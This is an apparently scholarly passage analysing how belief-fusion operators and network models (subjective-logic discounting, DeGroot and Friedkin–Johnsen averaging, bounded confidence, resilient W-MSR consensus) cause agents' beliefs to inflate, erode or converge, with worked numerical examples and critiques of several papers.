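| Mutual trust | Rounds to pass 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 460 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 11 |
| 1 | 6 |

Lowering trust only delays the problem. Replacing the standard operator with evidence-based discounting makes the problem worse, because evidence-based discounting passes on a fixed share of the evidence, however much there is. If that share is one half, evidence grows by 50% every round, and the agents pass 0.99 in the ninth round instead of the fifty-fifth.

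Cumulative fusion is meant to reduce uncertainty when the evidence is new. Vasilakes and colleagues note that uncertainty tends to zero as they fuse more annotators' opinions, which is reasonable when each annotator has judged the example separately. Ann and Bob are like two annotators who copy each other's labels and count each copy as another judgement.

Alvim and colleagues know that the evidence is repeated, and interpret the repetition as reinforcing the belief. The rule could therefore describe people who grow more convinced each time a friend repeats something, but it can't also be a rule for how a rational agent should update. The description would need to be tested against real conversations, and the paper contains only simulations.

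### How averaging and weighted fusion erase belief

For two agents with identical opinions, averaging fusion takes the mean of r and the discounted amount g·r. Each round therefore multiplies the evidence by

(1 + g)/2.

At any trust below 1, g is also below 1 as long as the agents have some evidence, so the evidence shrinks every round. As the evidence approaches zero, g approaches p, and the factor approaches (1 + p)/2. At a trust of 0.5, the agents eventually lose a quarter of their remaining evidence per round, and at a trust of 0.9 they lose a twentieth.

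Agents with the most evidence lose it fastest, because when R is large, g is close to zero and each round removes almost half of what they have. If Ann and Bob each started with 98 favourable pieces instead of three, they would have 50 after one round, 26 after two and fewer than three after six.

This happens even if the agents start with different beliefs. Let M be the larger of their two evidence totals. Discounting leaves at most p·M of the neighbour's evidence, so neither agent can have more than M(1 + p)/2 after the next round. Both totals therefore fall to zero at least geometrically.

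Weighted fusion also uses each opinion's confidence. A discounted opinion has p times the confidence of the original, so for identical opinions the factor is

(1 + p·g)/(1 + p).

Under weighted fusion, the factor that multiplies an agent's evidence each round approaches (1 + p²)/(1 + p) as the evidence approaches zero, where p is the trust. At a trust of 0.5 this limit is 0.833, compared with 0.75 for averaging. At zero trust the factor is 1, because weighted fusion ignores a vacuous opinion. The long-run loss is fastest at a trust of about 0.41, where it is 17% per round. With plenty of evidence the factor is close to 1/(1 + p), so agents with strong evidence and high but incomplete trust still lose nearly half their evidence in a round.

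Alvim and colleagues accept that uncertainty might be expected to grow when the question concerns a single fact, because opposing evidence cancels. They point out that uncertainty also grows for repeatable processes, and they correctly attribute this to the discounting. All the evidence in both of their examples is favourable, so none of it cancels.

### Averaging with an opinion that never changes

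Both opinions change in the calculation above. Ouattara and colleagues prove what happens when one stays fixed. Their system, PaTAS, attaches an opinion to each learned weight in a neural network. During training, it revises that opinion by averaging fusion with an opinion derived from the latest batch of data. They wanted to know whether the revised opinions converge.

Let ω_n be the changing opinion after n revisions, with belief b_n and uncertainty u_n, and let q be the fixed one, with belief b_q and uncertainty u_q. If ω_0 has some uncertainty, the theorem says that ω_n converges to q. For belief, the distance shrinks by an exact factor at each step:

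|b_{n+1} − b_q| = λ_n·|b_n − b_q|, where λ_n = u_q/(u_n + u_q).

The same holds for disbelief. Uncertainty moves towards u_q without overshooting, so λ_n approaches 1/2. The convergence is geometric, because λ_n never exceeds u_q/(m + u_q), where m is the smaller of u_0 and u_q.

Evidence counts make the result easier to see. Averaging replaces r_n with the mean of r_n and r_q, so when both opinions have some uncertainty, the gap between them halves every time:

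r_{n+1} − r_q = (r_n − r_q)/2.

The factor λ_n differs from 1/2 at first only because belief isn't proportional to evidence.

If only one of the two opinions is dogmatic, it overrides the other. The changing opinion therefore moves to q in one step if the other opinion is dogmatic, and never moves if it is dogmatic itself. PaTAS avoids the second case by starting every weight with a vacuous opinion.

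A vacuous q has no evidence, so by the theorem, repeated averaging with it drives an agent's evidence towards zero. Suppose Ann has eight favourable pieces of evidence and keeps averaging her opinion with that of a neighbour she doesn't trust at all. Over four rounds, her evidence falls to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and her probability from 0.9 to 0.83, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.6. After ten rounds, her probability is 0.502. Ouattara and colleagues point out this erosion but still prefer averaging for combining a neuron's inputs, because cumulative fusion would push neurons with many inputs towards dogmatic opinions.

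The proof covers only part of the full system's behaviour. During training, the revision opinion changes from batch to batch, and PaTAS follows each fusion with a multiplication that the theorem leaves out. The PaTAS paper leaves open whether the combined procedure converges, and reports that in its experiments the opinions fluctuated within a narrow band once the network's accuracy had settled.

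For Ann and Bob, the theorem applies if Bob stops updating. His discounted opinion is then the fixed q, and under averaging fusion Ann ends up with q as her own opinion. If Bob stays at 0.9 and she trusts him at 0.5, she settles at 0.7. Her initial evidence doesn't affect this result, even if it was better than his. When both agents update, each moves halfway towards a discounted copy of the other's opinion, which is also losing evidence, so they drift down to the base rate together.

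### Agents who disagree

So far all the evidence has pointed the same way. Alvim and colleagues also simulated opposed agents, using cumulative fusion only. They restrict this part to questions about single facts, with a base rate of 0.5, and describe three cases:

- Consensus: both agents start on the same side of 0.5. They become certain of the answer they both favour, as in the examples above.
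- Balanced opposite: the agents start equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides. They end up undecided.
- Unbalanced opposite: they start on opposite sides, but one is more extreme. The agent that transmits more evidence wins, and both end up on its side.

In the unbalanced case, the paper reports that agents who start too far apart "radicalize", meaning that their probabilities go to 0 or 1, while agents who start closer together settle on a moderate value on the winning side. To locate the boundary, the researchers took different starting opinions for Ann and used a binary search to find a starting opinion for Bob to which both agents would eventually converge. The resulting curve resembled a logistic function, which is S-shaped. The researchers suggest that agents radicalize when the proportion of favourable to unfavourable evidence keeps changing, and stay moderate when it is stable.

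These observations come from simulations. The paper doesn't prove any of the cases, and it gives calculating the limits as the next step. The limits turn out to depend on whether opposing evidence cancels. The paper calls for this cancellation but leaves it out of the update formula.

In the balanced example, Ann starts with a probability of 0.3 and Bob with 0.7, each with an uncertainty of 0.6, and they trust each other completely. Ann has 1.33 pieces of evidence against the claim, and Bob has 1.33 for it. After one round, both have 1.33 pieces of evidence on each side and a probability of 0.5.

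If opposing evidence cancels, both opinions are vacuous after one round and stay that way. If it doesn't cancel, each agent's evidence doubles in every later round, equally for and against, and both agents become certain that the probability is 0.5.

| Round | Probability, either way | Uncertainty with cancelling | Uncertainty without cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 / 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 |
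| 2 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 1 | 0.0015 |

According to the paper's text, the agents become vacuous, which requires cancelling. The plot shows only the projected probability, which is the same in both versions, so it doesn't show whether the simulation cancelled anything. With partial trust the agents approach 0.5 more gradually, but one version still ends with maximum uncertainty and the other with minimum.

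The difference matters once a third agent joins. Suppose that after ten rounds both agents hear from Carol, whom they trust completely and who has eight new pieces of favourable evidence. If they had cancelled opposing evidence, they would adopt her probability of 0.9. Otherwise, they would have about 683 pieces on each side and move only to 0.503. Counting every original piece once, without cancelling, gives 0.82.

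In the unbalanced case, the choice also changes the probability the agents reach. Suppose Ann starts at 0.3 and Bob at 0.9, again with full trust. Together they have 8 pieces of evidence for the claim and 1.33 against it. The table includes a third treatment, based on van der Heijden and colleagues' advice to keep adding evidence and cancel only when someone has to make a decision.

| Treatment of opposing evidence | Round 1 | Round 2 | Limit | Uncertainty in the limit |
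|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancels | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.857 | 0 |
| Cancels after every round | 0.794 | 0.870 | 1 | 0 |
| Cancels only for a decision | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.857 | 0.286 |

Without cancelling, opposed agents can't radicalize. After an update, the favourable share of an agent's evidence is a weighted mean of its own previous share and its neighbour's. If Ann starts with a share of 0 and Bob with a share of 1, and they have some trust in each other, both shares lie strictly between 0 and 1 after the first round. In later rounds, both shares stay within the range set by the two first-round shares, so neither agent's probability can approach 0 or 1.

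Cancelling after every round has the opposite effect. If the agents trust each other equally, the less certain one eventually runs out of evidence for its side and switches to the other's. They then agree, and cumulative fusion makes them certain. Even a slight initial imbalance leads to this outcome, so an unbalanced pair never settles on a moderate value.

The paper reports both endings, but neither version of the rule produces both for agents with equal trust. Cancelling only for a decision doesn't produce both either, because it leaves the probabilities the same as without cancelling. The simulation may have used a step that the paper doesn't describe, or the paper may have counted very high probabilities as 1.

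A boundary of roughly the right shape does appear without cancelling. At full trust, both agents converge to Bob's starting probability P_B, when that is above 0.5, if Ann starts at

P_A = P_B/(4P_B − 1).

If Bob starts at 0.9, Ann would have to start at about 0.35. Adding the mirror image of this formula for cases where Bob starts below 0.5 gives an S-shaped curve that falls from 2/3 to 1/3 as Bob's starting probability rises from 0 to 1. But the curve separates pairs that end up more extreme than Bob started from pairs that end up less extreme, and neither kind reaches certainty. This result also conflicts with the paper's account of distance. If Ann starts at 0.45, closer to Bob, they end at 0.97, while if she starts at 0.3, they end at 0.857 because her stronger opposing evidence lowers the final probability.

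The printed conditions for the cases also fail at partial trust, because they compare Ann's opinion with Bob's discounted opinion even though Bob discounts hers as well. Suppose Ann starts at 0.3, Bob starts at 0.8, and each trusts the other at 0.5. Discounting moves Bob's probability to 0.65, which is closer to 0.5 than Ann's 0.3 is, so the condition predicts that both will come to reject the claim. Applied from Bob's side, the same condition predicts that both will accept it. Both do end up accepting it, with or without cancelling, because Bob has more evidence and their trust is equal.

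The condition for a balanced pair has the same flaw. If trust is equal and below 1, the condition can hold for both agents only if both start at 0.5. The paper's verbal description, that the agents support opposite views with the same probability, is correct when trust is equal.

Anyone who uses the radicalization result therefore has to state when opposing evidence cancels. That choice doesn't affect the results for agents who start on the same side, or the loss of belief under averaging fusion, which at partial trust removes all evidence, whichever side it supports.

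## Many agents with fixed trust

In a larger network, agents' eventual beliefs depend on who listens to whom as well as on how each update works. The clearest results come from DeGroot's model of repeated averaging. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) uses this model to study when a society of agents who update this way learns the truth.

### Trust as weights

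Let x_i(t) be agent i's belief after t rounds, and m_ij the weight that i gives to j's belief. Each agent's weights, including the one on itself, sum to one. The update is

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j m_ij·x_j(t),

or x(t+1) = M·x(t) for the whole network. If Ann gives 0.7 to herself and 0.3 to Bob, while Bob gives 0.2 to Ann and 0.8 to himself, starting beliefs of 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.69 and 0.84 after one round and 0.735 and 0.81 after two. The gap halves each time, and both agents approach 0.78.

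A network reaches consensus from any starting beliefs if every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and beliefs don't cycle. If Ann adopted Bob's belief each round and he adopted hers, for example, they would swap 0.6 and 0.9 forever. To rule out such cycles, the lengths of all the loops in the network must have no common divisor above 1. It is enough for one agent to give its own belief some weight, because that adds a loop of length 1, but this isn't necessary. In an example from Golub and Jackson, one agent listens equally to a second and a third, the second listens only to the first, and the third listens only to the second. The loops have lengths 2 and 3, so beliefs settle. If the third agent listens only to the first instead, every loop has even length and beliefs oscillate.

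Averaging never takes a belief outside the current range, so the highest belief can't rise and the lowest can't fall. The proof shows that the gap between them shrinks because the agents' new beliefs have a part in common. Ann and Bob both give at least 0.2 to her old belief and at least 0.3 to his, so half of each new belief is the same for both. Only the other half can differ, so the gap halves. In a larger network, two agents may have no source in common at first, but the conditions guarantee that after enough rounds, every belief contains some share of every starting belief. If every belief then contains at least a share c of the same agent's starting belief, the gap has shrunk to at most 1 − c of its original size. Each further batch of as many rounds shrinks it at least as much again, so the gap tends to zero.

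This argument needs only one agent whose belief reaches everybody. *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics* (2020) gives the exact condition, known as Berger's criterion, which is that agents reach consensus if and only if some power of M has a column without zeros. A network can therefore reach consensus even if some agents listen to others but have no listeners themselves.

To find the value on which the agents agree, let s_i be the weight of agent i's starting belief in the consensus. Starting the process one round later must lead to the same consensus, so s·x(0) = s·M·x(0) whatever the starting beliefs. That requires s = s·M, or

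s_j = Σ_i s_i·m_ij.

An agent has more influence when influential agents listen to it. For Ann, s_A = 0.7·s_A + 0.2·s_B. Since s_A and s_B sum to one, s_A = 0.4 and s_B = 0.6. The consensus is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.78.

An agent's influence depends on its position in the network, not on how much it knows. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) works through a case from John French's 1956 forerunner of the model, in which three agents in a row each average their own belief equally with those of their neighbours. The influence weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, so the middle agent has 1.5 times the influence of either neighbour, even if all three know the same amount. This is a milder form of double counting. DeGroot's agents also hear their own views come back and treat them as new. Because an average stays within the range of its inputs, this repetition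 can't create certainty, but it does change how much each agent's evidence counts. Golub and Jackson note that one round of averaging can even be correct Bayesian updating, if the agents' errors are independent and normally distributed and the weights match the precision of each source. The agents go wrong by keeping the same weights in later rounds.

### How weights differ from discounting

Suppose Ann gives a claim a probability of 0.6, Bob gives it 0.9, and Ann's trust in Bob is 0.3. Both models give Bob's probability a weight of 0.3. DeGroot puts the other 0.7 on Ann's own belief, so she moves to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69. Discounting turns the other 0.7 into uncertainty, which is multiplied by the base rate of 0.5, so the probability in Bob's report becomes 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. Ann then fuses the discounted report with her own opinion.

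In the table, Ann's trust in Bob is 0.3 and Bob's trust in Ann is 0.2. In the fusion rows, Ann again starts with half a piece of favourable evidence and Bob with eight pieces.

| Rule | Ann after one round | Bob after one round | Both in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Discounting, cumulative fusion | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Discounting, averaging fusion | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
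| Discounting, weighted fusion | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.5 |

DeGroot's weights must also sum to 1. If Ann starts listening to Carol, she must take weight from Bob or from herself, whereas under the update rule she can trust ten people at 0.9 each. An agent that doubts every source, including itself, cannot express this with weights. To turn trust into weights, a modeller must therefore decide how much Ann trusts herself. If she trusts herself at 1 and Bob at 0.5, her weights are 2/3 and 1/3.

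Extra neighbours make the faults of the update rule worse. Suppose every agent has k neighbours and trusts none of them above p. Under averaging fusion, the largest evidence total shrinks each round to at most (1 + kp)/(1 + k) of its previous size, as long as nobody is dogmatic. With p = 0.5, this bound is 75% for one neighbour and 55% for ten. Two groups with no contact would both end at the base rate and appear to agree. Under cumulative fusion, ten neighbours supply up to ten times as much repeated evidence per round as one, so agents on the same side become certain about ten times as fast.

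### What keeps a network divided

Robert Abelson noticed in the 1960s that models of this kind nearly always end in agreement, although real communities often stay divided. He asked "what on earth one must assume" to produce two groups that keep disagreeing.

The simplest reason for lasting disagreement is that some groups don't listen to each other. Each group that listens only to itself settles on its own value, provided its beliefs don't cycle, and anyone outside who listens to several groups ends up in between. Suppose Ann and Bob settle at 0.78, and another pair that listens only to itself settles at 0.3. Erin gives a weight of 0.5 to herself, 0.3 to Ann and 0.2 to the other pair. She ends at (0.3 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.3)/0.5 = 0.588, whatever her starting belief.

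A little trust between the groups is enough to end such a division. If Ann gave even 1% of her weight to the other pair and they gave none back, she and Bob would eventually move all the way to 0.3. If each group gave the other 1%, they would reach a compromise, but the gap would shrink by only 2% per round. It would take about 34 rounds to halve, so an early observer could easily think the division was permanent.

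An agent that gives itself all the weight never changes its belief. If there is only one such agent, everyone who hears it, directly or indirectly, converges to its belief. If two such agents hold different beliefs, the network cannot reach consensus.

Dogmatic opinions have a similar effect under the update rule, but the balance between opposing dogmatists depends on the fusion operator. Suppose Bob is certain that the bridge is safe, Carol is certain that it isn't, and Ann trusts Bob at 0.5 and Carol at 0.8. Discounting lets through 2 pieces of evidence from Bob and 8 from Carol each round. Under cumulative fusion, Ann's probability that the bridge is safe approaches 2/10 = 0.2, and her uncertainty approaches 0. If she instead averages her own opinion and the two discounted opinions all at once, her probability and uncertainty both settle at 0.29. With DeGroot weights in the ratio 5 to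 8, her probability would settle at 0.38. Cumulative fusion favours the more trusted source most strongly because the limit on a source's evidence grows with p/(1 − p) instead of p.

Few people are completely fixed, so Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen let each agent keep part of its weight on its starting belief:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i·Σ_j m_ij·x_j(t) + (1 − λ_i)·x_i(0).

Here λ_i is the agent's susceptibility to influence. At λ_i = 0 the agent is completely stubborn, and if every λ_i is 1, the model is DeGroot's. (The tutorial gives 0 for the DeGroot case at one point, which is a slip.) Beliefs converge to a single fixed point whenever every agent is at least partly stubborn or hears, directly or indirectly, from someone who is. With Λ as the diagonal matrix of susceptibilities and I as the identity matrix, the fixed point is

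x* = (I − ΛM)⁻¹·(I − Λ)·x(0).

If Ann and Bob keep their earlier weights but each has a susceptibility of 0.5, the formula reduces to two equations:

x_A = 0.35·x_A + 0.15·x_B + 0.30

x_B = 0.10·x_A + 0.40·x_B + 0.45

The solution is x_A = 0.66 and x_B = 0.86. The beliefs have moved closer, but a gap of 0.2 remains permanently. At a susceptibility of 0.9, the gap is still 0.055. If only Bob is stubborn, even slightly, both agents end at his starting belief of 0.9, because he keeps returning to it and Ann does not return to hers. Lasting disagreement requires at least two stubborn agents with different starting beliefs.

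The tutorial applies the model to a group of four that Friedkin and Johnsen studied, with beliefs measured on a scale that includes negative values. Agent 3 gives all its weight to itself. The table shows the final beliefs the formula gives.

| Case | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | −1 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Nobody else anchored | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
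| Each anchored in proportion to its self-weight | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Agents 2 and 3 completely stubborn | 0.39 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.37 |

In the last case, agents 1 and 4 start at opposite extremes and end with almost the same belief, because the stubborn agents' beliefs alone determine where they settle. According to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, experiments on small and medium-sized groups support the Friedkin–Johnsen model, while most models of opinion formation lack such support.

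### Neighbours who count only above a threshold

Agents may also ignore some of their neighbours entirely. Bounded-confidence models make this depend on how close two beliefs are, so the set of influential neighbours changes as beliefs move. Khanjanianpak and Lin (2026), in *Joint Trust-Distrust Structure Shapes Belief Propagation and Collective Dynamics*, make it depend on fixed trust instead. They give each relationship separate levels of trust τ and distrust δ, both between 0 and 1, since you can trust someone in some respects and distrust them in others. A neighbour influences an agent only if

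- net trust, τ − δ, is above a trust threshold, and
- the conflict between the two, τ + δ − 1, is below a conflict threshold.

The conflict measure is called the "uncertainty degree", but it falls as the uncertainty u in an opinion rises. If τ and δ are the belief and disbelief of a trust opinion, the measure equals −u. A complete stranger, for whom u is highest, therefore passes the conflict test easily.

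In the simulations, 1,000 agents started with beliefs spread evenly between −5 and 5, and each continuously moved its belief towards those of its influential neighbours. When everyone was linked to everyone and trust was independent of distrust, the agents reached consensus at most combinations of thresholds. Above a trust threshold of about 0.87, they did not reach consensus no matter how much conflict they tolerated. Near the boundary, separate groups formed, each with its own belief. With stricter thresholds, no agent changed its belief.

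The figure of 0.87 makes sense in terms of stubborn agents, which have no influential neighbours and so never change their beliefs. Two of them are enough to prevent consensus. If trust and distrust are independent, 0.13²/2 or about 0.85% of relationships pass that threshold, which leaves each agent with eight or nine influential neighbours on average. About one agent in 5,000 would have none, compared with about seven in 1,000 at a threshold of 0.9. Khanjanianpak and Lin use a "comfort index", the expected number of influential neighbours per agent, with a value of one as a reference line, though they warn that this isn't the exact boundary. In a large random network, an index of one would be far too low for consensus, since more than a third of the agents would have no influential neighbour.

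Trust and distrust usually move in opposite directions, and building this into the simulations shrank the region of consensus. With a perfect negative correlation and no noise, distrust is always 1 − τ and the conflict measure is always zero, so any conflict threshold below zero blocks all communication. The same correlation makes a strict trust test easier to pass, so at a trust threshold of 0.8, one relationship in ten qualifies instead of one in fifty. Cutting the average number of neighbours to 100 also made consensus harder. It hardly mattered whether those links were spread evenly or concentrated on a few hubs, although each estimate of the region's boundary comes from a single simulated network.

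Hubs, the best-connected agents, affected the belief the agents converged on. Khanjanianpak and Lin gave the hubs beliefs near +5 and the most trust. With thresholds of 0.2 for trust and 0.8 for conflict, the consensus moved towards the hubs' side. With thresholds of −0.8 and 0, it moved to the opposite side, even though the hubs were the most trusted agents. This reversal depends on how the model generates distrust. Unless the correlation between trust and distrust is perfect, distrust falls by less than trust rises, so the most trusted relationships also have the highest conflict scores, and a low conflict threshold removes them first. The reversal could be expected outside the model only if data on real relationships showed the same pattern.

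### When agreement is accurate

Agents can reach a consensus that is badly wrong. Golub and Jackson suppose that each agent's initial belief is the truth plus an independent error that averages zero. They call a growing society wise if its consensus approaches the truth as the number of agents increases. They show that a society is wise if and only if the largest influence weight approaches zero.

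The consensus error is an average of the individual errors, weighted by each agent's influence s_i. If the individual errors are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², the consensus has variance σ²·Σ s_i². *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an effective sample size, 1/Σ s_i², and applies it to populations of language models. The effective sample size equals the number of agents only if all have the same influence.

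When links are mutual and everyone weights their contacts equally, an agent's influence is its share of all link ends. If a hub is in contact with 100 people who otherwise listen only to themselves, it has 101 of the 301 link ends, counting each agent's link to itself once, and so about a third of the influence. Together, the 101 agents are only as accurate as about nine independent ones.

An agent doesn't need much attention to dominate. In another of Golub and Jackson's networks, each follower gives a leader 10% of its weight and keeps the rest, while the leader spreads 10% of its own weight over the followers and keeps the rest. The leader then has half of all influence, however many followers there are. Even with a million agents, the consensus is no more accurate than an equal average of four agents' initial opinions. If the followers gave the leader only 1%, its influence would fall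 to about 9%, because its influence depends on how much attention it receives relative to how much it gives.

The direct attention an agent receives can also be a misleading guide to its influence. Suppose agents stand in a line, and each gives 75% of its weight to the agent in front and 25% to the one behind. The agent at the front gives the 75% to itself. Only one other agent listens to it directly, yet in a long line it has two thirds of the influence. Golub and Jackson show that a society is wise if no small group receives vastly more attention than it gives, and if small groups don't confine their attention to a tiny part of society.

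*Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) finds that accuracy also depends on how much weight agents give popular neighbours. Extra weight undermines accuracy, while reduced weight promotes it. How quickly agents agree doesn't indicate how accurate they are. If everyone copies one person, they agree at once on that person's error. If everyone keeps nearly all their weight on their own opinion and spreads the rest evenly, they approach the truth, but very slowly.

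The wisdom result requires independent errors, so it does not rule out a mistake that everybody shares. It also assumes that everyone starts with some information. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops that assumption and finds that networks that would be wise under DeGroot's model may end up using only a fraction of the available signals. Opinions with uncertainty mass have an advantage here because an agent who knows nothing can say so instead of supplying a number. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) finds that when agents act in sequence, the order gives some of them so much influence that society learns incorrectly on most natural networks.

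### Populations that keep observing

In Golub and Jackson's model, each agent receives one signal and then only talks to other agents. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) describes a result by Jadbabaie and colleagues that basic connectivity is enough to overcome any single agent's influence if new information keeps arriving.

Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe (2026), in *Imprecise Belief Fusion Improves Multi-agent Social Learning*, study agents that both observe evidence and fuse their beliefs. Two yes-or-no propositions, such as whether there are casualties at each of two sites, give four possible situations. An agent's belief is the set of situations it considers possible. In each round, an agent receives evidence with one probability and meets a random partner with another. Evidence rules out situations, but each observation has a fixed error rate for each proposition.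 At an error rate of 0.4, an observation points to the true situation 36% of the time and to the one that is wrong on both propositions 16% of the time.

When two agents meet, they measure the similarity of their sets by dividing the number of situations in both sets by the number in at least one. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, both agents keep only the shared situations. Otherwise, both keep every situation in either set. "Precise" fusion uses a threshold of zero. Suppose one agent considers the true situation and a false one possible, and another considers the same false situation and a third one possible. Precise fusion leaves both certain of the false situation, because it is the only one they share. Their similarity is 1/3, so with a threshold of 1/3 they would keep all three situations.

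Liu, Lawry and Crosscombe first calculated which consensuses are stable for every combination of evidence rate and fusion rate. A consensus is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. At an error rate of 0.3, the true consensus was the only stable one in about 30% of combinations under precise fusion, and in about 50% with a threshold between 1/3 and 1/2. Without errors, both figures were just over 70%, so imprecision brought no benefit.

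They then simulated an infinitely large population in which 97% of agents started out certain of the completely false situation. With an error rate of 0.4 and evidence and fusion rates of 0.5, precise fusion led every agent to the false belief. A threshold of 1/3 led them all to the truth, while a threshold of 3/4 left them permanently undecided. Very imprecise fusion prevented consensus even when 97% started with the correct belief. When agents observed often and fused rarely, they usually found the truth at every level of imprecision.

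Simulations with 100, 200 and 400 agents, averaged over 50 runs for each setting, gave similar results. They used weaker starting biases, with 85% or 70% of agents expected to favour one belief. Imprecise fusion helped more in the larger populations.

Part of the benefit comes from how the model treats certainty. Once an agent considers only one situation possible, it stops collecting evidence, and contradictory evidence couldn't change its mind anyway. Only a disagreement with another agent can reopen the question. Agents that always keep some uncertainty don't have this problem, so they may gain less from imprecise fusion. The study also lets any agent meet any other, and leaves networks with limited contacts to later work.

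### Dropping extreme neighbours

In the models so far, agents report their beliefs honestly. Under DeGroot's rule, one agent that always reports 1 will eventually draw everyone who hears it to 1, even if they give it only 1% of their weight. Resilient consensus methods limit this damage without anyone having to work out who is lying.

The best-known algorithm of this kind is W-MSR (weighted mean subsequence reduced). Each agent assumes that at most F of its neighbours are faulty or dishonest. It discards the F highest reports above its own belief and the F lowest below it. If there are fewer than F reports on one side, it discards all of them. It then averages the rest with its own belief. Suppose Ann is at 0.6, F is 1, and her neighbours report 0.5, 0.55, 0.65, 0.7 and 1. With equal weights, she drops 0.5 and 1 and moves to 0.625, compared with 0.667 if she had kept every report.

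*r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) explains that, in a suitable network, the honest agents reach consensus on a value within the range of their starting beliefs, using only local information. A false report that survives the filter can't pull Ann's belief outside that range, because it lies between reports from honest agents or between one of them and Ann's own belief. But the agents aren't guaranteed to settle on any particular value in the range, so they may agree on an inaccurate one. The filter can also discard the report of the one honest neighbour who has inspected the bridge, if it differs sharply from everyone else's.

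Filtering requires more links than ordinary averaging because agents discard some of their information. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) proves that (2F + 1)-robustness is sufficient if no honest agent has more than F bad neighbours. (F + 1)-robustness is necessary, and some 2F-robust networks fail. With F = 1, the smallest network that meets the sufficient condition is five agents who all hear one another.

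Agents can fail to agree even in a network with many links. In one example, two groups have 50 agents each, and everyone hears their whole group and exactly one person in the other. Splitting this network would require removing at least 50 agents. Yet if one group is at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, each agent with F = 1 discards its only outside source as extreme, so the groups stay divided forever, even though nobody is lying. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes the stronger requirement as a trade-off for an algorithm that needs little computation. According to *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022), exact agreement needs only 3f + 1 agents in total and a connectivity of 2f + 1 when up to f agents may send different lies to different neighbours.

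These filters replace trust in particular neighbours with an assumption about how many of them, F, are bad. That helps an agent that has no track records for its neighbours. But if F is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the agent discards good information and may be cut off from the network. The filters also work on single numbers, so an agent that fuses opinions could still accept a moderate report of 0.7 backed by a million invented inspections. It would have to limit the evidence behind each report as well as its probability.

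## Stopping repetition from inflating or eroding belief

Honest agents can also inflate evidence by passing it on. Suppose Ann tells Bob her opinion of the bridge, Bob tells Carol, and Carol tells Ann. They trust each other fully and use cumulative fusion. Only Ann has inspected the bridge, once, with a favourable result, so she has one piece of evidence and a probability of 0.67. Bob adopts her opinion and Carol adopts his. Carol then reports one favourable piece of evidence to Ann, who adds it to her own and moves to 0.75. Although nobody inspects the bridge again, Ann has 6 pieces and a probability of 0.875 after a second round, and 19 pieces and 0.95 after a third.

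*Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) calls this fault "data incest" and attributes it to loops in the exchange of information. Ann remembers her first opinion and also receives it back through the other agents, so she counts it twice.

Averaging fusion has the opposite fault. Bob starts with no evidence, so when he averages with Ann's one piece he gets 0.5. Carol also starts with none and averages with Bob's 0.5 to get 0.25. Ann then averages her one piece with Carol's 0.25 and ends the first lap with 0.625. A good repair would leave all three with one piece of evidence, however long they kept talking.

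Škorić and colleagues define double counting as fusing opinions whose evidence is dependent, and they call two observations independent if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Taken literally, this would rule out fusing almost all useful evidence. Two separate inspections of one bridge tend to agree because both depend on its condition, so a favourable result from one makes a favourable result from the other more likely. The definition should require independence only given the true state of what is being observed, in this case the bridge's condition.

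### Persuasion bias and overconfident robots

Economists and engineers have both studied this mistake. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) defines "persuasion bias" as people's failure to allow for repetition in what they hear. Agents in its model average each other's estimates, as in DeGroot's model, so an agent's influence again depends on its connections as well as its accuracy. The group's estimate is correct only in a balanced network, where the total weight that each agent receives, including from itself, is one.

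Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, tested this on people. Groups of four estimated an unknown number. Each person received a private signal, then exchanged estimates along fixed links for 16 periods and was paid for accuracy. In one network the four were linked in a ring, each to two neighbours, so the theory predicts equal weights for their signals. In an unbalanced network it predicts weights of 38%, 7%, 19% and 36% for the first to fourth people. The third and fourth people each spoke to two others, but the fourth has more weight because one of those listeners was the first person, whom everybody heard.

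Estimates in the ring moved towards equal weights. In the unbalanced network, the weights came close to the predicted ones after people had practised for several rounds. Participants could see a map of the network throughout, and perfectly rational agents could have combined the signals correctly in 16 periods, so knowing who talks to whom didn't remove the bias. An earlier, independent experiment on other networks had found that influence came from listening to many people rather than being heard by many. Brandts and colleagues reran that experiment's unbalanced network and again found results consistent with persuasion bias.

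The loss of accuracy in their network is modest. With the predicted weights, the consensus is as accurate as an equal average of 3.2 signals would be, although four were available. Engineers worry more about false certainty, because robots that pool measurements usually add up their information instead of averaging it.

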